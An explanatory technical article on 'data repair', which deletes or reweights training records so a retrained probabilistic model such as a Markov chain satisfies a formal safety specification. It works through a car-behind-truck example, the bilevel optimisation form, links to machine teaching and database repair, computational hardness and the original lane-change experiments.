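# Data repair for machine learning: dropping corrupted training examples so that the retrained model meets a formal specification

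## What is data repair, and what does one need to know to follow it?

Data repair means changing a machine-learning model's training data so that the retrained model meets a stated requirement. An engineer trains a model, checks it against the requirement and finds that it fails. The engineer then looks for the smallest change to the data, usually the fewest examples to delete, that makes the model pass when it is retrained from scratch. The name and formulation come from a handful of papers published between 2016 and 2018. They deal mostly with controllers, the programs that decide what a car, a robot or a network node does next.

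Ordinary training fits a model to examples without aiming to meet any further requirements, so a model that fits well on average can still fail in rare and unacceptable ways. *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of further requirements a user might have: a robot arm should not come within five metres of a human operator during any phase of an operation, and a car should eventually get across a four-way intersection. A *specification* is a requirement of this kind, stated precisely enough for a computer to check.

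### Learning by counting

A *training set* D is the collection of examples used to train a model, and a *learner* is the procedure that produces the model, written ML(D), from those examples. *Retraining* means running the same learner on a changed set D′, with nothing carried over from the old model. Data repair changes the model's parameters only by changing the training set and retraining.

The models in the original papers are small, and their learner is simple enough to run on paper. Take a car that has come up behind a slow truck. A log holds 200 decisions made in that position, with these (purely illustrative) results:

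| What followed | Records | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| The car changed lane or slowed down (safe) | 180 | 0.900 |
| The car kept following the truck | 15 | 0.075 |
| The car collided | 5 | 0.025 |

The model is a *Markov chain*, which is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. This one has three states: "behind the truck", "safe" and "collided". A car that keeps following the truck stays in "behind the truck" and faces the same probabilities again, however long it has been there. The other two states are final, so a car never leaves them.

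The learner has to choose the three probabilities for a car behind the truck. *Maximum-likelihood estimation* chooses the values under which the log as recorded would have been most probable. If the probabilities are p_safe, p_follow and p_crash, the log has a probability proportional to

p_safe^180 · p_follow^15 · p_crash^5,

and the learner maximises this product subject to the three adding up to 1. At the maximum, 180/p_safe, 15/p_follow and 5/p_crash must all be equal. If one of them were larger than another, shifting a sliver of probability towards it would make the log more probable. Each probability is therefore proportional to its count, and the whole procedure comes down to counting and dividing by 200. Retraining is just as easy. Delete one collision record and the estimates become 180/199, 15/199 and 4/199. All three have moved, though only one record went.

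This is a simplified version of the controller that *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models* (Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, 2016) used to introduce the method. The original chain has seven states: a starting state, one each for moving into the left and right lanes, one each for having arrived there, and two for staying in lane, at the same speed or a lower one. Ghosh and colleagues estimated its probabilities from simulated car traces. The chain has no collision state and met their lane-change requirement without repair, so a version that fails needs its own counts.

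By 2018 the work had moved to *Markov decision processes*, in which the next-state probabilities depend on a chosen action as well as on the current state. For the car, steering left, braking and carrying straight on would each have their own set of next-state probabilities, whereas the simple chain combines the choice and its outcome. A decision process also has a reward function, which gives each state a number for how desirable it is. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Under a fixed policy, the process behaves like a Markov chain again, so understanding the chain is enough to follow most of the reasoning.

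### Stating the requirement and checking it

The original papers mainly use *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) for their specifications. A PCTL requirement has the form Pr∼b[ψ], where ψ describes a path (a sequence of states the model may run through), b is a probability, and ∼ is one of <, ≤, > and ≥. A state satisfies the requirement if the total probability of the paths that start there and fit ψ stands in the relation ∼ to b.

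Path descriptions use two basic operators, "next" and "until", and "until" can carry a limit on the number of steps. The operator that matters most here is F, "eventually", which is shorthand: Fφ means "true until φ", so a path fits as soon as φ holds anywhere along it. For the slow truck, Ghosh and colleagues write

Pr>0.99[F (changedLane or reducedSpeed)].

The running example differs only in allowing equality. It requires that the car eventually reach a safe state with probability at least 0.99. The paper calls this formula a safety property, although textbooks usually classify "something good eventually happens" as a liveness property and use "safety" to mean that something bad never happens. The formula doesn't mention collisions, so a collision counts against the model only because a car that has crashed never reaches the safe state.

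*Model checking* is the computation that decides whether a model satisfies such a formula. For the truck it takes one equation. Let x be the probability that a car now behind the truck eventually reaches safety. After one step, the car is safe with probability 0.900. With probability 0.075 it is back behind the truck, where its chance is x once more. With probability 0.025 it has collided, and its chance is zero. So

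x = 0.900 + 0.075x

x(1 − 0.075) = 0.900

x = 0.900/0.925 = 180/185 ≈ 0.973.

The result is below 0.99, and the learned chain fails.

Adding up the rounds gives the same number. The car is safe within one step with probability 0.900, within two steps with probability 0.9675, and within three with probability about 0.9726, and the sum approaches 0.973. A specification with a step limit would use these partial sums. Ghosh and colleagues remark that a real controller would need time-bounded properties of that kind. Plain "eventually" puts no limit on how long the car may sit behind the truck before it does something.

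The fraction 180/185 leaves out the 15 records of a car that kept following, because following only delays the outcome. Every run of the chain eventually ends in safety or in a crash, in the proportion 180 to 5. Deleting all 15 of those records and retraining the model would therefore leave x unchanged, even though tailgating is bad driving. Deleting a single collision record would raise x to 180/184, or about 0.978, which is still too low to meet the specification. How much a record matters can't be judged from the record alone, because it depends on both the specification and the learner.

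Larger chains need one such equation for each state, and software solves them; the paper uses a model checker named PRISM. The answer is exact for the learned chain, but with 200 records we can judge only roughly how well that chain describes real traffic.

The repaired model must lie in the *safety envelope*, the papers' term for the set of all models that satisfy every stated safety property. For the truck, x equals p_safe/(p_safe + p_crash), so the envelope consists of the chains in which a collision is at most one ninety-ninth as likely as a safe move. In the learned chain, a collision is one thirty-sixth as likely as a safe move, so the chain is well outside the envelope.

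According to Ghosh and colleagues, a model trained on noisy data can fall outside the envelope, and data repair serves to "identify and drop the corrupt data points" so that the retrained model lies inside it. Their formal definition consists of a permitted set of changes to the data, a cost function for those changes, and the condition that the retrained model satisfies the specification. It does not require a deleted point to be wrong, so the word "corrupt" is stronger than the definition justifies. The calculation would be the same whether the five collision records came from a faulty sensor or from five real crashes.

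### Where the method came from

Shalini Ghosh, Patrick Lincoln and Ashish Tiwari of SRI International, a research institute in California, and Xiaojin Zhu of the University of Wisconsin wrote the 2016 workshop paper. Their general programme, which they called Trusted Machine Learning, joined two existing lines of work. Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of systems by computation, had been studying since 2011 how to adjust a probabilistic model until it satisfies a temporal-logic formula. Zhu worked on *machine teaching*, which starts with a desired model and looks for a training set that would lead the learner to it.

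A 2015 paper by Shike Mei and Zhu, listed on Zhu's publication page *Adversarial Machine Learning, Security, and Trustworthy AI*, had already used machine teaching to find the best possible attack on a learner through its training set. Data repair borrows that formulation and replaces the attacker's goal with a specification. The same page lists another workshop paper from 2016, by Gabriel Cadamuro, Ran Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu, and describes it as repairing training data so that the model predicts certain test items correctly. So the term also had a looser sense from the start, in which a few known right answers take the place of a logical formula.

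The 2016 paper proposed two repairs, model repair and data repair. A second version, *Trusted Machine Learning* by Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues (2017), appeared at the AAAI workshops, and its full title still names only those two. A patent application by Ghosh, Lincoln and Ramamurthy (2017), *Systems and Methods for Machine Learning Using a Trusted Model*, published in December 2017, also covers reward repair. Susmit Jha joined the original four authors for the 2018 paper, which set out all three repairs for Markov decision processes.

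*Model repair* changes the trained model's transition probabilities as little as possible so that the model satisfies the specification. *Data repair* changes the training set as little as possible so that the model learned from it satisfies the specification. *Reward repair* changes the reward function of a decision process so that the best policy under the new rewards satisfies the specification.

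Ghosh and colleagues also set an order for using these methods. In the 2018 version, the engineer first trains a model without regard to the specification, then checks it and stops if it passes. If it fails, the engineer tries model repair or reward repair, depending on whether the probabilities or the rewards can be changed. The engineer turns to data repair only if that has no solution, then retrains and checks again. If the retrained model also fails, the procedure stops and reports that none of these methods could satisfy the specification. The 2016 paper has the same sequence without reward repair. Ghosh and colleagues explain there that data repair may be needed because model repair permits only small adjustments to existing transitions, and sometimes no such adjustment is enough.

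Data repair is meant for noisy data, but the procedure starts it when model repair fails, without first checking the data for noise. Whether model repair fails depends on the model and the specification, so a chain trained on a clean log can still end up in data repair if the specification is strict enough. A chain trained on a bad log, meanwhile, can pass after a small adjustment to its probabilities, which leaves the bad records in the log for the next person who trains on it.

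The term also covers somewhat more than deletion. The 2016 paper introduces it as modifying the features or labels of training examples, and both papers note that similar formulations are possible for adding or replacing points, but they work out only deletion in detail.

### The older meaning of "repair" in databases

Database theorists used the word "repair" long before it was applied to machine learning. They use it for tables that break their own rules. A common rule is the functional dependency, written X → Y, which *The Cost of Representation by Subset Repairs* (2024) defines as satisfied if every two rows that agree on X also agree on Y. In a fleet register, for instance, the number plate should determine the type of vehicle. If one row lists a plate as a truck and another lists the same plate as a van, at least one row is wrong.

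A *subset repair* deletes rows until all such rules hold, and an optimal one deletes as few as possible. An *update repair* instead changes the values in individual cells. In *Computing Optimal Repairs for Functional Dependencies*, Livshits, Kimelfeld and Roy (2017) gave an algorithm that finds an optimal subset repair in polynomial time for certain sets of dependencies, and proved that the problem is computationally hard for all other sets.

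Database repair and data repair both look for the fewest deletions that make a formal condition true, but a database constraint applies to the rows themselves, while in data repair the constraint applies to the model that a learner extracts from the rows. A broken functional dependency always shows up in some particular pair of rows, and deleting rows can never break a dependency that already holds. In data repair, by contrast, the 200 truck records can all be well formed and consistent with one another while the learned chain still violates its constraint, and no particular pair of records is responsible. Deletion can also make matters worse, since removing ten of the safe records lowers x from 180/185 to 170/175, about 0.971.

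Recent work uses "repair" in a sense that lies between the two. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) starts from recorded demonstrations of a task and a temporal specification. The method checks each demonstration separately, alters only those that violate the specification, and then uses the result to help train a policy. The stated aim is a policy with the highest possible probability of satisfying the specification, but the repair step considers only individual demonstrations. *CaDO* (2026) applies formal verification to datasets of causal-reasoning questions, and likewise flags and corrects individual examples. Since each question has a right answer, the outcome can be scored. More than 95% of the flagged examples were defective, and at most 1% of the clean ones were flagged by mistake. On one dataset, however, the method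 caught only about half of the cases in which someone had altered a stated causal link.

In the truck log, all five collisions violate "eventually safe" when checked one at a time, so a method that repairs single recordings would alter all five. Data repair in the sense of Ghosh and colleagues starts instead from the learned chain. If the engineer had required a probability of only 0.95, the chain would have passed at 0.973, and all five records would have stayed in the training set.

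## How is the cheapest repair stated as an optimisation problem?

In 2018 Ghosh and colleagues gave data repair a formal definition. The engineer starts with a data set D, a specification φ and a collection Feas_D of data sets that count as permitted changes of D. Data repair then means finding a data set D* such that

D* ∈ Feas_D and ML(D*) ⊨ φ, with cost(D, D*) as small as possible.

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". In the truck example, D is the log of 200 records, Feas_D contains every log that can be made by deleting records from D, and the cost is the number of deletions. The definition doesn't specify Feas_D or the cost, so the engineer has to choose both, and either choice can change which records the repair deletes.

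### Two problems, one inside the other

The expression ML(D*) hides a whole training run. Training is usually an optimisation problem in its own right, so data repair written out in full has a second optimisation problem among its constraints. Mathematicians call this a *bilevel problem*. In the notation of the 2018 paper it reads:

minimise E_T(D, D′) over D′ and Θ*

subject to M_Θ* ⊨ φ,

Θ* ∈ argmin_Θ [R_L(D′, Θ) + λΩ(Θ)],

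g(Θ) ≤ 0 and h(Θ) = 0.

E_T is the cost, here called "teaching effort". Θ stands for the model's parameters, which for the truck are the three probabilities. The second line requires the model with parameters Θ* to satisfy the specification. The third line is the training run, where R_L measures how badly a model fits the changed data, Ω penalises complicated models, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and argmin denotes the set of parameter values that minimise the total. The last line holds the constraints that the model must obey regardless of the data, such as that probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1.

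The engineer controls only D′, and the parameters Θ* follow from it through the third line.

For the truck, R_L is the negative log-likelihood, there is no penalty, and the inner problem is solved by counting. If s safe records and c collisions remain in the log, the requirement is s/(s + c) ≥ 0.99, or c ≤ s/99, so the nested problem reduces to one inequality between two counts. Larger Markov models need *parametric model checking*, which does the corresponding algebra by computer. Most other learners have no such formula.

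The ∈ in the third line matters when several models fit the changed data equally well. Read literally, the bilevel form accepts D′ if any of the best-fitting models satisfies φ, but a real learner returns only one of them, which may violate φ. In the extreme case, an engineer could satisfy the bilevel form by deleting all 200 records from the truck log and picking a safe chain, because every chain fits an empty log equally well. The definition at the start of this section avoids this problem because ML(D*) is a single model.

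### Teaching a learner that one already knows

The bilevel form comes from machine teaching. Many data sets lead a given learner to the same model, and in *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) gives the teacher the task of finding the best of these data sets. The teacher already has the model, but sometimes training data is the only way to convey it to the learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) gives the example of a geologist who knows how to classify rocks but can pass that knowledge on to her students only by showing them well-chosen samples.

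An attacker who can change a victim's data but not the victim's code is in the same position. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) states this attack as a two-level optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the data in the outer problem, and the victim trains on it in the inner one. The attacker minimises the sum of a risk, which measures how far the trained model falls short of the attacker's goal, and an effort, which measures how much the data changed. If the risk is zero when the model meets the goal and infinite when it doesn't, the goal becomes a hard constraint and the attack has the same form as data repair.

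One experiment of this form uses the yearly numbers of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data falls by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. A fictitious attacker wants to hide the trend by altering the figures until the slope is no longer negative. If effort is measured as the sum of squared changes, the attack that takes the least effort spreads small changes over the whole century, and no year changes by more than about five days (calculated from the rounded slope). If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters only the last year, by roughly 170 days. An analyst looking for tampering would easily spot that single large change but might never notice the small ones.

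Data repair deletes as few records as possible from the original log, so it looks for the largest remaining log whose retrained model meets the specification. Ordinary machine teaching typically looks for the smallest training set that produces the desired model. For the truck, a single safe record would be enough, since a learner trained only on that record estimates p_safe = 1. Data repair also accepts any model inside the safety envelope, while machine teaching usually targets one particular model.

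Data repair, like machine teaching, requires knowing the learner, because a repair computed for one learner may not work for another, even a closely related one. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* illustrates this with linear regression: one example lying on the target line is enough to teach that line to ordinary least squares, but ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero, will learn a flatter line from the same example. In the truck log, suppose the learner adds one imaginary record to each of the three outcomes before dividing, a common way to avoid estimates of exactly zero. With one real collision left in the log, the retrained chain would then reach safety with probability 181/183, or 0.989, and fail the specification. The engineer would have to delete all five collisions to raise the probability to 181/182, or 0.995.

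### A switch for every record

Ghosh and colleagues attach a variable to each record so that a solver can choose the data set. In their 2018 paper, 1 means that the record stays and 0 means that it is dropped. Their 2016 paper uses the opposite coding. In this section, w_i is the weight with which record i stays in the log, so 1 − w_i is the amount dropped.

Both papers describe multiplying each data point by its variable. The sensible reading is that this weight multiplies the record's contribution to the training objective, so that a record with weight 0 has no effect on the model. Multiplying the record itself by 0 would leave a row of zeros in the training data. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) apply the weight to the objective in *On the Trade-Off Between Actionable Explanations and the Right to Be Forgotten*, where the learner minimises the sum of w_i times the loss on record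 i. They study which people's data, if deleted on request, would most damage the advice a model gives to others.

If records can only be deleted whole, the cheapest repair for the truck is to delete four of the five collision records. The log has 180 safe records, so at most 180/99 ≈ 1.82 collisions may remain, which means one. Deleting four collisions gives 180/181 = 0.9945, and the chain passes, whereas deleting three gives 180/182 = 0.9890, and it fails. Deleting any other kind of record doesn't help.

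The engineer can also protect records known to be reliable by fixing their weights at 1. If a police report confirms one of the collisions, the repair has to delete the other four. If reports confirm two, deletion can achieve at most 180/182, so no repair exists.

The same scheme extends to adding and replacing records. Each added record needs its own switch, which starts at 0, and someone has to supply the candidates. In the truck log, five collisions need 495 safe records to balance them, so the engineer would have to find 315 more. Replacing records takes about as few changes as deleting them. Changing four collisions into safe outcomes gives 184/185 = 0.9946, while changing three gives 183/185 = 0.9892. Replacing is harder to defend than deleting, however, because each relabelled record now describes a safe manoeuvre that may never have happened.

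### What the cost should count

Counting deletions treats all records as equally dispensable. In the truck log, four deletions remove 2% of all records but 80% of the records about collisions. An engineer who reports only the 2% figure would leave out the loss of most of the collision data.

One remedy is to set each record's deletion cost by how far the engineer trusts its source. Zhu's general form of machine teaching already allowed different costs for different items. Suppose three of the collisions come from a sensor with a known fault and cost 1 each to delete, while the other two were filmed by a dashboard camera and cost 10 each. The cheapest repair deletes the three doubtful records and one of the filmed ones, at a cost of 13. It still deletes four records, but the jump in cost from 3 to 13 shows that the faulty sensor can't account for the whole violation. However, the engineer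 has to judge the costs before the calculation, and the formalism provides no check on them.

The cost compares two data sets, but the learner turns each data set into a model, so the cost can also include a term for lost accuracy. After four deletions, the truck chain has probabilities 180/196, 15/196 and 1/196. The original log, with its five collisions, is about 55 times less probable under this chain than under the unrepaired one. If the four deleted records were real crashes, this drop measures how much worse the repaired model describes the road. If they were false, the drop should not count as a loss. Mei and Zhu's attacker also prefers a model close to the original, because it is less likely to attract attention.

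### Fractions of a record

The 2018 formulation requires weights to be 0 or 1, but in their worked examples Ghosh and colleagues assign probabilities of dropping records and use a solver for continuous variables. With fractional weights, a collision with weight 0.5 counts as half a collision, and the cheapest repair is different.

The weights of the five collisions must now add up to at most 180/99 = 1.818. Each collision can keep a weight of 4/11, or 0.364, so the amounts dropped add up to 3.18 records. Whole deletions are a special case of fractional ones, so no repair with whole deletions can drop fewer than 3.18 records, and at least four deletions are necessary. Four are also enough here, since the collisions are interchangeable. In other models, there may be no set of the rounded-up size that works.

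Many other fractional repairs drop the same total of 3.18. One deletes three collisions entirely, drops 0.18 of a fourth and leaves the fifth alone. The one a solver returns depends on the exact objective, which differs between the two papers. In 2016 Ghosh and colleagues minimised the Euclidean norm of the amounts dropped (the square root of the sum of their squares). In 2018 they maximised the Euclidean norm of the weights kept. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) uses a simpler objective, the sum of the amounts dropped, for a closely related problem.

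| Cost | Five equal drops of 0.636 | Three whole drops and one of 0.182 | Cheaper repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016: squared norm of the drops, smallest wins | 2.02 | 3.03 | Equal drops |
| 2018: squared norm of the kept weights, largest wins | 195.66 | 196.67 | Whole drops |
| Moitra and Rohatgi: sum of the drops, smallest wins | 3.18 | 3.18 | Tie |

The two objectives disagree for the same reason as at Lake Mendota. One large drop in weight has a larger sum of squares than several small drops with the same total, so minimising the squares of the drops spreads them out. Maximising the squares of the kept weights concentrates the drops, because a weight of 1 and a weight of 0 have a larger sum of squares than two weights of a half. When every weight is 0 or 1, both papers' objectives rank repairs by the number of deletions.

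Ghosh and colleagues (2018) print the cost as |D| minus the norm, without squaring the norm. An untouched log of 200 records therefore has a cost of 200 − √200, or about 185.9, and a log with four deletions has a cost of 200 − √196 = 186. This ranks the repairs correctly, but the value means little on its own. If the norm were squared, the cost would equal the number of deletions.

Rounding either fractional solution to the nearest whole numbers does not give the smallest valid repair. Rounding the equal drops of 0.636 deletes all five collisions, one more than necessary. Rounding the other solution deletes only three, and the retrained chain fails the specification. Dropping each collision independently with probability 0.636 leaves at most one in the log only about 40% of the time. Training with the fractional weights satisfies the specification, but it produces a reweighted log rather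 than a list of records to remove.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

A log of 200 records has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 61 digits. About 65 million of them contain exactly four records. A brute-force search retrains the model without each candidate subset. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that, at a microsecond per set, trying every way to remove 10 records out of 100 would take about 200 days, and trying every way to remove 11 would take about four and a half years.

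The truck example avoids this because its requirement can be written as a sum over records. The condition s/(s + c) ≥ 0.99 is equivalent to 0.01s − 0.99c ≥ 0. Each safe record contributes +0.01 to the left-hand side, each collision contributes −0.99, and each record of continued following contributes nothing. The total for the full log is −3.15. Deleting a collision raises the total by 0.99, and no other deletion raises it, so deleting four collisions brings it above zero. An engineer needs only to sort the records by contribution and delete the lowest ones until the total is at least zero.

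In general, records cannot be sorted this way, because the effect of deleting one depends on which others have been deleted. Mei and Zhu describe bilevel problems as *NP-hard* in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They replace the inner problem with the equations that hold at its optimum. This works if the learner's objective is convex, so that every local minimum is also a global one, and the data can change in arbitrarily small steps. Deletion doesn't allow such steps because each record is either kept or dropped, which is one reason to allow fractional weights.

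With linear classifiers, choosing which records to drop is the hard part, even when the specification is trivial. A *hard-margin support vector machine* learns a straight boundary with every training example on its correct side. It returns a model only if the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that such a boundary exists. Suppose an engineer has no safety requirement and only wants the learner to return a model. The cheapest repair is then the smallest set of examples whose deletion makes the rest separable. Each example gives one linear inequality in the unknown coefficients of the boundary, so the task is to find coefficients that violate as few inequalities as possible. Amaldi and Kann (1995) study this NP-hard problem in *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems*. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much in the worst case. According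 to Kann's (2000) catalogue of optimisation problems, even the version with equations instead of inequalities has no efficient algorithm guaranteed to stay within a constant factor of the minimum, and inequalities are harder still.

The same difficulty arises in linear regression. Moitra and Rohatgi ask how few samples an analyst must remove before a particular coefficient falls to zero, which is data repair with the specification that the coefficient be zero. Brute force takes time proportional to 2ⁿ for n samples. For the fractional version, where each sample gets a weight between 0 and 1, they found an exact algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n for any fixed number of variables d, but with an exponent that grows like d³. They also proved, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, that the exponent must grow with d. Some optimal solution always has at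 most d + 1 weights that aren't 0 or 1, so with thousands of samples and a handful of variables, that solution keeps or removes almost every sample entirely.

Showing that a repair works is much easier than showing that it is the smallest possible. Deleting a proposed set and retraining once is enough to check that it works, but proving it minimal requires ruling out every smaller set. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) report that general-purpose integer optimisation often found small sets whose removal reverses the sign of a coefficient, but that proving no small set exists remained a serious bottleneck in three or more dimensions. A practical method for data repair may therefore return a set that works, with no assurance that it is the smallest. This may be acceptable to an engineer who only needs a passing model, but it is more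 of a problem if the size of the set is used to measure how bad the data were.

Konrad and Kuschnig study another exception besides the truck, regression slopes for which the effect of deleting a set of records is the ratio of a sum over the deleted records to a sum over the remaining ones. Their method starts from a guess at the largest achievable ratio and uses it to score each record. It then selects the k records with the highest scores, computes the ratio for that set and uses it as the next guess. When the set stops changing, it is the best one of size k, found without enumeration. This answers the budgeted question of how much k deletions can do at most, and trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the specification holds gives the minimum number of deletions. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) uses the same link between the budgeted question and the minimum in the other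 direction, to argue that Moitra and Rohatgi's hardness result also applies to budgeted questions about regression. This is compatible with Konrad and Kuschnig's exact method, because the method covers a single slope and assumes that any adjustment for other variables has already been made.

### No repair, or too many

Data repair has no solution when no permitted data set makes the learner produce a model inside the safety envelope. The two confirmed collisions above are one cause. Another is a log that lacks the behaviour the specification requires. If the car had never changed lane or slowed down in any of the 200 records, no deletion could produce a chain that reaches safety, although the envelope contains many chains. With fractional weights, there can also be repairs but no cheapest one. If the threshold is "more than 0.99" instead of "at least 0.99", the collision weights must add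 up to less than 1.818, and any weights that meet this limit can be replaced by slightly cheaper ones that also meet it.

More often, several repairs tie for the minimum. The truck log has five minimum repairs, each of which keeps a different collision record. All five lead to the same chain, so the specification gives no reason to prefer one, and the engineer can't use the calculation to determine which of the five records is trustworthy.

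Minimum repairs can also lead to different models. Suppose the specification required the car to be safe after a single step with probability at least 0.99. Records of continued following would then count against the chain as much as collisions do, and only one of the 20 collision and following records could stay with the 180 safe ones. There are therefore 20 minimum repairs, each deleting 19 records. In five of them, the remaining record is a collision, and the retrained chain crashes with probability 1/181 at each decision. In the other fifteen, the remaining record is of following the truck, and the retrained chain never crashes. Both chains meet the specification, but each gives probability zero to an outcome in the original log, so neither could have produced that log.

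Konrad and Kuschnig show that for continuous data the most influential set of a given size is almost surely unique. That rules out exact ties in influence, but a specification sets a threshold, and removing any one of several sets of the same size can bring the model past it, by different margins. An engineer could choose the set with the widest margin, or the one whose records come from the least trusted source. Either rule amounts to a second cost function, and the engineer should choose it before seeing which records it would remove.

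## How is the problem solved for Markov models, and what did the experiments show?

For Markov models, Ghosh and colleagues turn data repair into an ordinary optimisation problem with a few unknowns. They group the records by type, give each group a weight to be solved for, and write the transition probabilities as ratios of those weights. A program derives a formula, in terms of the weights, for the probability that the specification constrains. A numerical solver then looks for the weights that satisfy the specification with the least change to the data.

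### From records to a formula

Grouping loses nothing in the truck log, because records of the same type are interchangeable. The 200 separate weights shrink to three: w_s, w_f and w_c, the shares of the safe, following and collision records that stay in the log. Maximum likelihood gives

p_safe = 180w_s/T, p_follow = 15w_f/T, p_crash = 5w_c/T,

where T = 180w_s + 15w_f + 5w_c. In a longer chain, each state has its own total T, made up of the records that leave that state.

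*Parametric model checking* does the same job as ordinary model checking but leaves the unknowns in. As Ghosh and colleagues describe it in their patent application, the checker removes states from the chain one at a time. Suppose a state s lies between s₁ and s₂. The car can go from s₁ to s₂ directly, or it can go to s, stay there for any number of rounds and then move on to s₂. The chance of staying for 0, 1, 2, … rounds contributes a factor 1 + Pr(s,s) + Pr(s,s)² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − Pr(s,s)). The checker therefore deletes s and gives the direct transition from s₁ to s₂ the probability

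Pr(s₁,s₂) + Pr(s₁,s) · Pr(s,s₂)/(1 − Pr(s,s)).

It repeats this until only the start and the target states remain.

The truck chain needs a single elimination. Put a start state in front of "behind the truck" and let it lead there with probability 1. No direct transition runs from the start to safety, so the first term is zero, and removing "behind the truck" leaves

x = p_safe/(1 − p_follow) = 180w_s/(180w_s + 5w_c).

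T and w_f have cancelled out. The requirement x ≥ 0.99 becomes w_c ≤ (4/11)w_s, which gives the same fractional repair as before.

Here the constraint is simple enough to solve by hand. In larger chains the formula is a ratio of two polynomials in many unknowns, and the constraint is no longer linear. Ghosh and colleagues obtain the formula from PRISM and pass it to AMPL, a language for describing optimisation problems to numerical solvers. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues had already combined parametric model checking with nonlinear optimisation in *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (2011), but their unknowns were corrections to the transition probabilities.

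Markov decision processes need one more step, because different parameter values can make different actions optimal, and the formula depends on which actions are optimal. Ghosh and colleagues first convert the process into a chain whose states are pairs of a state and an action. They then divide the space of unknowns into boxes that each have a single formula, solve the problem in each box, and keep the solution with the lowest objective value.

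### The lane-change study

The 2016 experiment used the seven-state car controller. Ghosh and colleagues tested it against three requirements:

| Requirement | Trained chain | Model repair | Data repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eventually changes lane or slows down, probability above 0.99 | Passes | Not needed | Not needed |
| 2. Eventually slows down, probability above 0.8 | Fails | Succeeds | Not needed |
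| 3. Eventually slows down, probability below 0.1 | Fails | "Infeasible" | Succeeds |

Requirements 2 and 3 contradict each other, and a car that met requirement 3 would hardly ever brake behind a slow truck. These requirements are useful for testing the algorithms, but the results don't show whether repair makes a controller safer.

For model repair, the chain had two correction variables, p and q. PRISM returned this formula for the probability of slowing down:

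0.0001(1817 + 16700p + 9800q − 20000pq).

At p = q = 0 it equals 0.1817, so the trained chain fails both the second and the third requirement. The formula is easier to interpret in factorised form:

1 − (0.49 − p)(1.67 − 2q).

These numbers match the training data in the patent application. The car starts a move to the left lane with probability 0.49 and to the right lane with the same probability. It completes the two moves with probabilities 0.89 and 0.78, which add up to 1.67. A car that doesn't complete a lane change eventually slows down. So p evidently lowers the probability of starting each lane change, and q lowers the probability of completing it.

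For the second requirement, the solver returned p = 0.3609 and q = 0.0601. On this reading, the probability of starting a lane change falls from 0.49 to 0.13 in each direction, and the probability of staying in lane rises from 0.02 to 0.74, which is a drastic change for a method meant to make small corrections. The printed values give a probability of 0.7999, slightly below the required 0.8, but rounding to four decimals is enough to explain the shortfall. The smallest repair lies right at the threshold, so an engineer who rounds it needs to aim slightly past the threshold and recheck the rounded chain.

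The third requirement is more puzzling, because the formula easily falls below 0.1. It equals 0.098 at p = −0.05 and q = 0. But those values would raise each lane-change probability to 0.54, making their sum greater than 1. The probability of staying in lane starts at only 0.02, so p can't go below −0.01.

Whether q can make up the difference depends on which transitions lose probability when the car completes more lane changes. If the transitions to slowing down lose it, q can fall almost to −0.10, because their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.20. The chance of slowing down could then drop to about 0.065, and the requirement would be feasible. If the transitions back to driving in lane at the same speed lose it, q can't go below −0.01, because their probabilities are only 0.01 and 0.02. The chance of slowing down then never falls below 0.155, so the requirement that probabilities lie between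 0 and 1 alone makes the problem infeasible.

Ghosh and colleagues give a further reason in the patent application. Using only p and q, model repair found no solution in a small neighbourhood of the trained chain. When they gave every transition its own correction variable, model repair met the third requirement too.

### Which driving records went

In the 2016 paper, Ghosh and colleagues report that data repair met the third requirement and that PRISM confirmed it, but they give no weights. The patent application has them. It sorts the simulated drives into eight groups by their route through the chain:

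| Route of the car | Weight in the log | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the left lane | 87.22 | 1 |
| Began moving left, then slowed down in lane | 98 | 0.18 |
| Began moving left, then stayed in lane at the same speed | 0.98 | 0.00001 |
| Moved to the right lane | 76.44 | 1 |
| Began moving right, then slowed down in lane | 19.6 | 0.00001 |
| Began moving right, then stayed in lane at the same speed | 1.96 | 0.00001 |
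| Stayed in lane, then slowed down | 1.8 | 0.00001 |
| Stayed in lane at the same speed | 0.2 | 1 |

These numbers must be the share of records kept in each group, although the patent application calls them probabilities of dropping a record. It describes groups with the value 1 as unchanged, and its formula multiplies each group's weight by these numbers.

With these shares, the probability of slowing down is 0.098, and the requirement holds. The repair removes about 37% of the total weight, nearly all of it from drives in which the car slowed down behind the truck, which counts as a success under the first requirement.

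Of the last two groups, the repair keeps the drives in which the car stays in lane at the same speed but removes nearly all records of the car leaving that state. As a side effect, the probability of slowing down from that state falls from 0.9 to 0.00009 per step in the retrained chain, so a car that enters it will follow the truck for about 11,000 steps on average before braking. The first requirement still holds because the car does slow down eventually.

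The value 0.00001 is presumably a lower bound that keeps the weights above zero, since the formula assumes that no transition disappears. If the engineer deleted the records outright, the car could never leave the state, and the formula would no longer describe the chain.

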